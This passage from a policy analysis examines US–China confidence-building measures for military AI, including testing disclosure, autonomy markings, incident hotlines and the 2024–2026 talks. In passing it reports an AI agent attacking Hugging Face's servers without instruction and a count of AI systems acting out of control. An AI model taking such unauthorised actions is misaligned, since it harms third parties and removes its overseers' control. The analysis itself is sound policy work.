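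A promise of human control would have changed nothing in the cargo ship episode, because people made every decision. The danger came from false information that several of them believed. A senior analyst's scepticism stopped the operation, which is an argument for keeping people in charge, but also for giving them time to check the machine's output and requiring them to do so.

### Information about testing

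Armed forces that explain how they test AI should give their rivals more confidence that the systems will behave as intended, and may also encourage one another to test more carefully. The most likely problem is that useful test results expose weaknesses. If a navy reveals that its recognition software misidentifies ships in heavy rain, an enemy knows when to attack. Schelling had the same worry about reconnaissance satellites.

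Horowitz and Scharre propose publicising the testing process, which reveals much less than the results would. The Berkeley workshop pointed to the "system cards" that AI companies already publish, which describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. But a government can describe an excellent procedure and then ignore it. The best compromise may be for both countries to agree on a set of tests, run them privately and tell each other which kinds of test they found useful. This would improve safety more than it would reassure either country, because neither would learn the other's scores.

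Security researchers have often shown that people who understand an AI system's weaknesses can make it fail. But no country is known to have suffered an attack because it shared military test data, so this danger remains a prediction.

Better testing could also make the remaining accidents look more suspicious. Suppose a country's systems cause eight accidental intrusions into a rival's territory or networks in a decade, and the country orders two more. A fifth of the intrusions are deliberate. If better testing cuts the accidents to two, half are deliberate, and the rival has more reason to read the next one as hostile. Preventing six accidents would normally outweigh the added suspicion, but the country would still need a convincing way to explain the remaining two accidents.

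### Marked vehicles and rules of conduct

Horowitz and Scharre suggest that uncrewed vehicles should signal when they are operating autonomously. A captain who knows that software is steering an approaching boat with no one aboard is less likely to read a strange turn as a threat. He also knows that shooting at the boat would not kill anyone.

If commanders think they can attack uncrewed vehicles with few consequences, marking them may lead to more shooting, though each incident would probably be less dangerous. China seized an American underwater drone in 2016, and players in the wargame described earlier sometimes escalated less when a lost aircraft was a drone. A government could also mark a remotely controlled boat as autonomous so that it could blame software for an aggressive manoeuvre. No case of such false marking is publicly known. Navies have some reason not to lie repeatedly, because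 they would lose the benefit of honest marks, but a navy might accept that loss for a single lie at the start of an attack.

Labels for AI-generated images and recordings have a similar weakness. They are meant to help a leader recognise a faked order or speech, but researchers have managed to remove them, and a forger can use a model that does not add any. A missing label therefore does not prove that a recording is genuine.

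Rules of conduct are more promising because outsiders can see whether a vehicle obeys them. A ship's radar can measure how close a boat came, whereas an inspector cannot determine intentions by examining software. Rules could set exact minimum distances, forbid simulated attacks and require uncrewed vehicles to turn away when another vessel sends an agreed signal. Software can follow such rules more consistently than a captain who may break them to appear brave.

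These rules would probably fail first where Washington and Beijing already disagree. Their 2014 rules are vague about distances, and the two governments dispute where those rules apply. Both problems would carry over to drones. Two fleets of autonomous boats might also provoke each other in ways that neither side's programmers foresaw, even if both fleets obeyed the rules, but this is less certain. Joint simulations could test for it before anyone deployed the boats.

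Areas closed to autonomous vehicles would be easy to monitor, but they could affect the parties as unequally as the Korean no-fly zones did. A ban near China's coast would disadvantage the United States far more than China.

### Incident notices and a convenient excuse

An incident notice should reach a government before that government treats a malfunction as an attack. Jiang proposes a US–China military hotline for this purpose. He worries that one country's automated cyber defences might respond to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Over the hotline, a government could tell its rival that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

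A government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. Blaming an AI is a more useful excuse than blaming a rogue officer, because there is nobody to put on trial and only the sender can examine the software that contains the evidence.

The following invented numbers show how to make the excuse of an accident less useful. Of 100 intrusions by AI systems, 80 are accidents and 20 are deliberate. If governments call 70% of each kind accidental, they send 56 true notices and 14 false ones. After a notice, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate is still 20%, so the notice doesn't help the recipient judge whether it was an accident.

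Now suppose that a notice counts only if the sender also stops the system and provides enough technical data for the recipient to confirm that it has stopped. Suppose too that governments do this after 60% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate intrusions, since stopping would defeat their purpose. Those responses come from 48 accidents and two intrusions, so the chance that an incident was deliberate falls to 4% when the sender responds this way. It rises to 36% when the sender does not. The response loses its value as evidence if the attacker has already got what it wanted, because it can then stop without giving anything up.

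No government is publicly known to have used the excuse that an AI system acted without orders, but real accidents are making it more believable. Huxiu mentions an AI agent that, without being told to, attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Governments will sometimes need to explain such an event truthfully, and a government that is lying can give the same explanation.

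### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House and the State and Commerce departments, and the Chinese one mainly from the foreign ministry and civilian technology agencies, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Neither list includes a defence ministry, although Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as focused on military applications. Brookings calls the delegations mismatched because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that China wanted the talks largely to stabilise relations, while the United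 States wanted to manage specific risks.

That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by the time of writing. It also notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American government.

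The Trump administration started again on 20 September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, as ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports. Within a week, both governments had announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel. The proposal came two days after CNN published the cargo ship story. Huxiu's article hints at a connection, but neither government has confirmed one.

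| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same principle |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", meeting again by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", meeting again in November, and a channel for "AI incidents"; AI must stay under human control |
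| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails"; humans involved in military decisions | Xi called for keeping AI under human control; nothing on military decisions or the channel |

The September texts agree on the substance but use different names for the technology. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but China's list of results used "AI" throughout. The difference matters because the two terms don't mean the same thing. A government that did not want to report the failure of a simple targeting program could say that the program was not superintelligence.

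The accounts of Shenzhen differ more. After the leaders met on 19 November, Trump said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" and had discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's Chinese-language account does not mention military decisions. It attributes the line about human control only to Xi, who said the two countries should ensure it, and reports that Trump offered to cooperate on "superintelligence", farm products and energy.

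Bessent may be describing a real private understanding, and China's silence does not mean it disagrees. But the reports rest on his television interview, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. In the fuller version quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), Bessent wants humans involved in "any military decisions" but rules out autonomy only for "major military actions". A ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile seems to break the first rule and obey the second. If the two governments rely on different parts of this statement, each could later accuse the other of cheating.

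The incident channel also showed no public sign of working by the time of the summit. Bessent had said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel and expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) found no start date in his remarks. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. So far, the two governments have only promised the channel in separate written statements, and it is too early to call this a case of non-implementation.

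Other disputes have not stopped the talks, which is a good sign because China has suspended talks in the past for comparable reasons. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the September negotiators kept American controls on chip exports off the agenda. The United States tightened those controls again just before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders still met. This is much weaker evidence than an answered call during a military confrontation.

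### What the specialists make of it

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that people should judge the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. They would not slow either country's AI development or alter the balance of power, and they have no means of verification or enforcement. In her view, they could still reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. Both governments see military advantages in AI and fear its effects on nuclear stability. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Lonergan adds that China also sees AI as a risk to Communist Party rule, so the two governments may mean different things by a security risk.

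Her standard is right, since it would be unfair to blame a telephone line for failing to limit weapons. But it should not excuse vagueness. Without verification, the channel depends on details that the governments can settle now, and they have not published any.

In a May commentary, CNAS (2026), which also published Horowitz and Scharre's list, calls military AI the most tractable topic for the two countries because both want to avoid unintended escalation. It expects talks at best to help prevent crises and keep them from escalating. Bessent's channel may not cover military AI. He has described it as a way to report serious incidents involving each country's advanced models, which could exclude an incident with an armed drone running older software. The crisis-communication memorandum that the two militaries are negotiating might cover such an incident, but neither government has said so.

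The most detailed joint proposals come from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. In September 2026 two participants published ideas for the US and Chinese governments. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. The other participant, Jiang, wanted to ban AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and to protect energy, finance and health care. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

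Limits on cyberattacks address a more likely danger than a machine launching nuclear missiles, but they are harder to check because an intruder's code does not reveal whether a person approved each step. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance*, published by Brookings, separates measures that prevent AI-powered crises from measures that limit the damage. According to a reply by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson accepts a broader difficulty, which is that analysts have no agreed way to estimate how likely any type of AI crisis is. An assessor therefore has no reliable baseline, and some of the measures may address crises that would never have happened.

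Xiao also argues that such measures require efforts to get beyond the security dilemma, in which each country's defensive steps frighten the other. If that means rivalry has to ease first, the Cold War hotline is a counterexample, because Washington and Moscow set it up while they were still enemies. Xiao's argument is more convincing for ambitious measures, since a government that thinks AI will decide the next war is unlikely to share much test data.

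The most practical suggestion is a narrow, regular forum. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren recommend learning from the 1998 maritime agreement. They find that the United States and China can keep such talks going when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both see some value in them. The maritime talks have lasted, but the two sides have quarrelled over the agenda, which shows that even a narrow scope can be hard to agree on. Regular meetings would at least let officials work out what a notice should contain before they have to send one.

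AsiaOne cites Freeman's doubts about the existing military hotline, and a dedicated AI line would have the same problem if nobody in Beijing could answer without instructions. But a message that begins "our system may have malfunctioned" is useful to the recipient, as the American calls were in 2020. China may be more willing to receive such messages than to send them.

### Tests for the incident channel

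Both governments could agree on the following tests before the first real alert. The numbers are suggestions, and writing some down matters more than choosing these exact ones.

- **What triggers a notice?** The trigger should be an effect that the other country might notice, such as an AI system entering its networks, crossing its border or interfering with its forces without authorisation. The sender should not have to know the cause first. Some threshold is essential. The British research group CLTR recorded 306 cases of AI systems acting out of control in July 2026 alone, according to Huxiu, or about ten a day, and few of them can have mattered to a foreign government. Huxiu also reports that the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat. As a trial, officials in each capital could separately sort the same 20 invented incidents. If they disagree about more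 than two or three, the rule is too vague.
- **Who answers?** Each country should name an office with staff on duty day and night who can acknowledge a notice without asking their leaders. The Treasury has led the American side so far, and Huxiu found that China had not said who would take the calls. Whoever receives a notice must be able to reach the military command within minutes.
- **How fast?** The sender should give a first warning within an hour of discovering the problem, even if it can only say that it is investigating. The recipient should acknowledge it within 15 minutes. The 48 hours' notice reported for the existing defence link would be useless here. No human channel can keep up with automated cyber defences, so the aim should be to reach leaders before they decide whether to retaliate.
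- **How does the sender know the notice arrived?** The system should return a time-stamped receipt automatically, and a duty officer should then confirm that a person has read the message. The agreement should state that neither receipt accepts the sender's explanation or any blame. Unannounced test messages every month would show whether the arrangement works at night and on holidays, and publishing the response times would let outsiders see when it began to deteriorate.
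- **What would show misuse?** One false notice would be hard to prove. It would be more telling if a government repeatedly reported "accidents" that helped its forces, left the system running after it had sent the notice, or refused to supply the technical data it had promised. Recipients can misuse the channel too, for example by demanding details that would mainly help them attack the system, or by withholding receipts during a dispute. Each side should keep a log of every notice, what the sender did next and what its own analysts later found.
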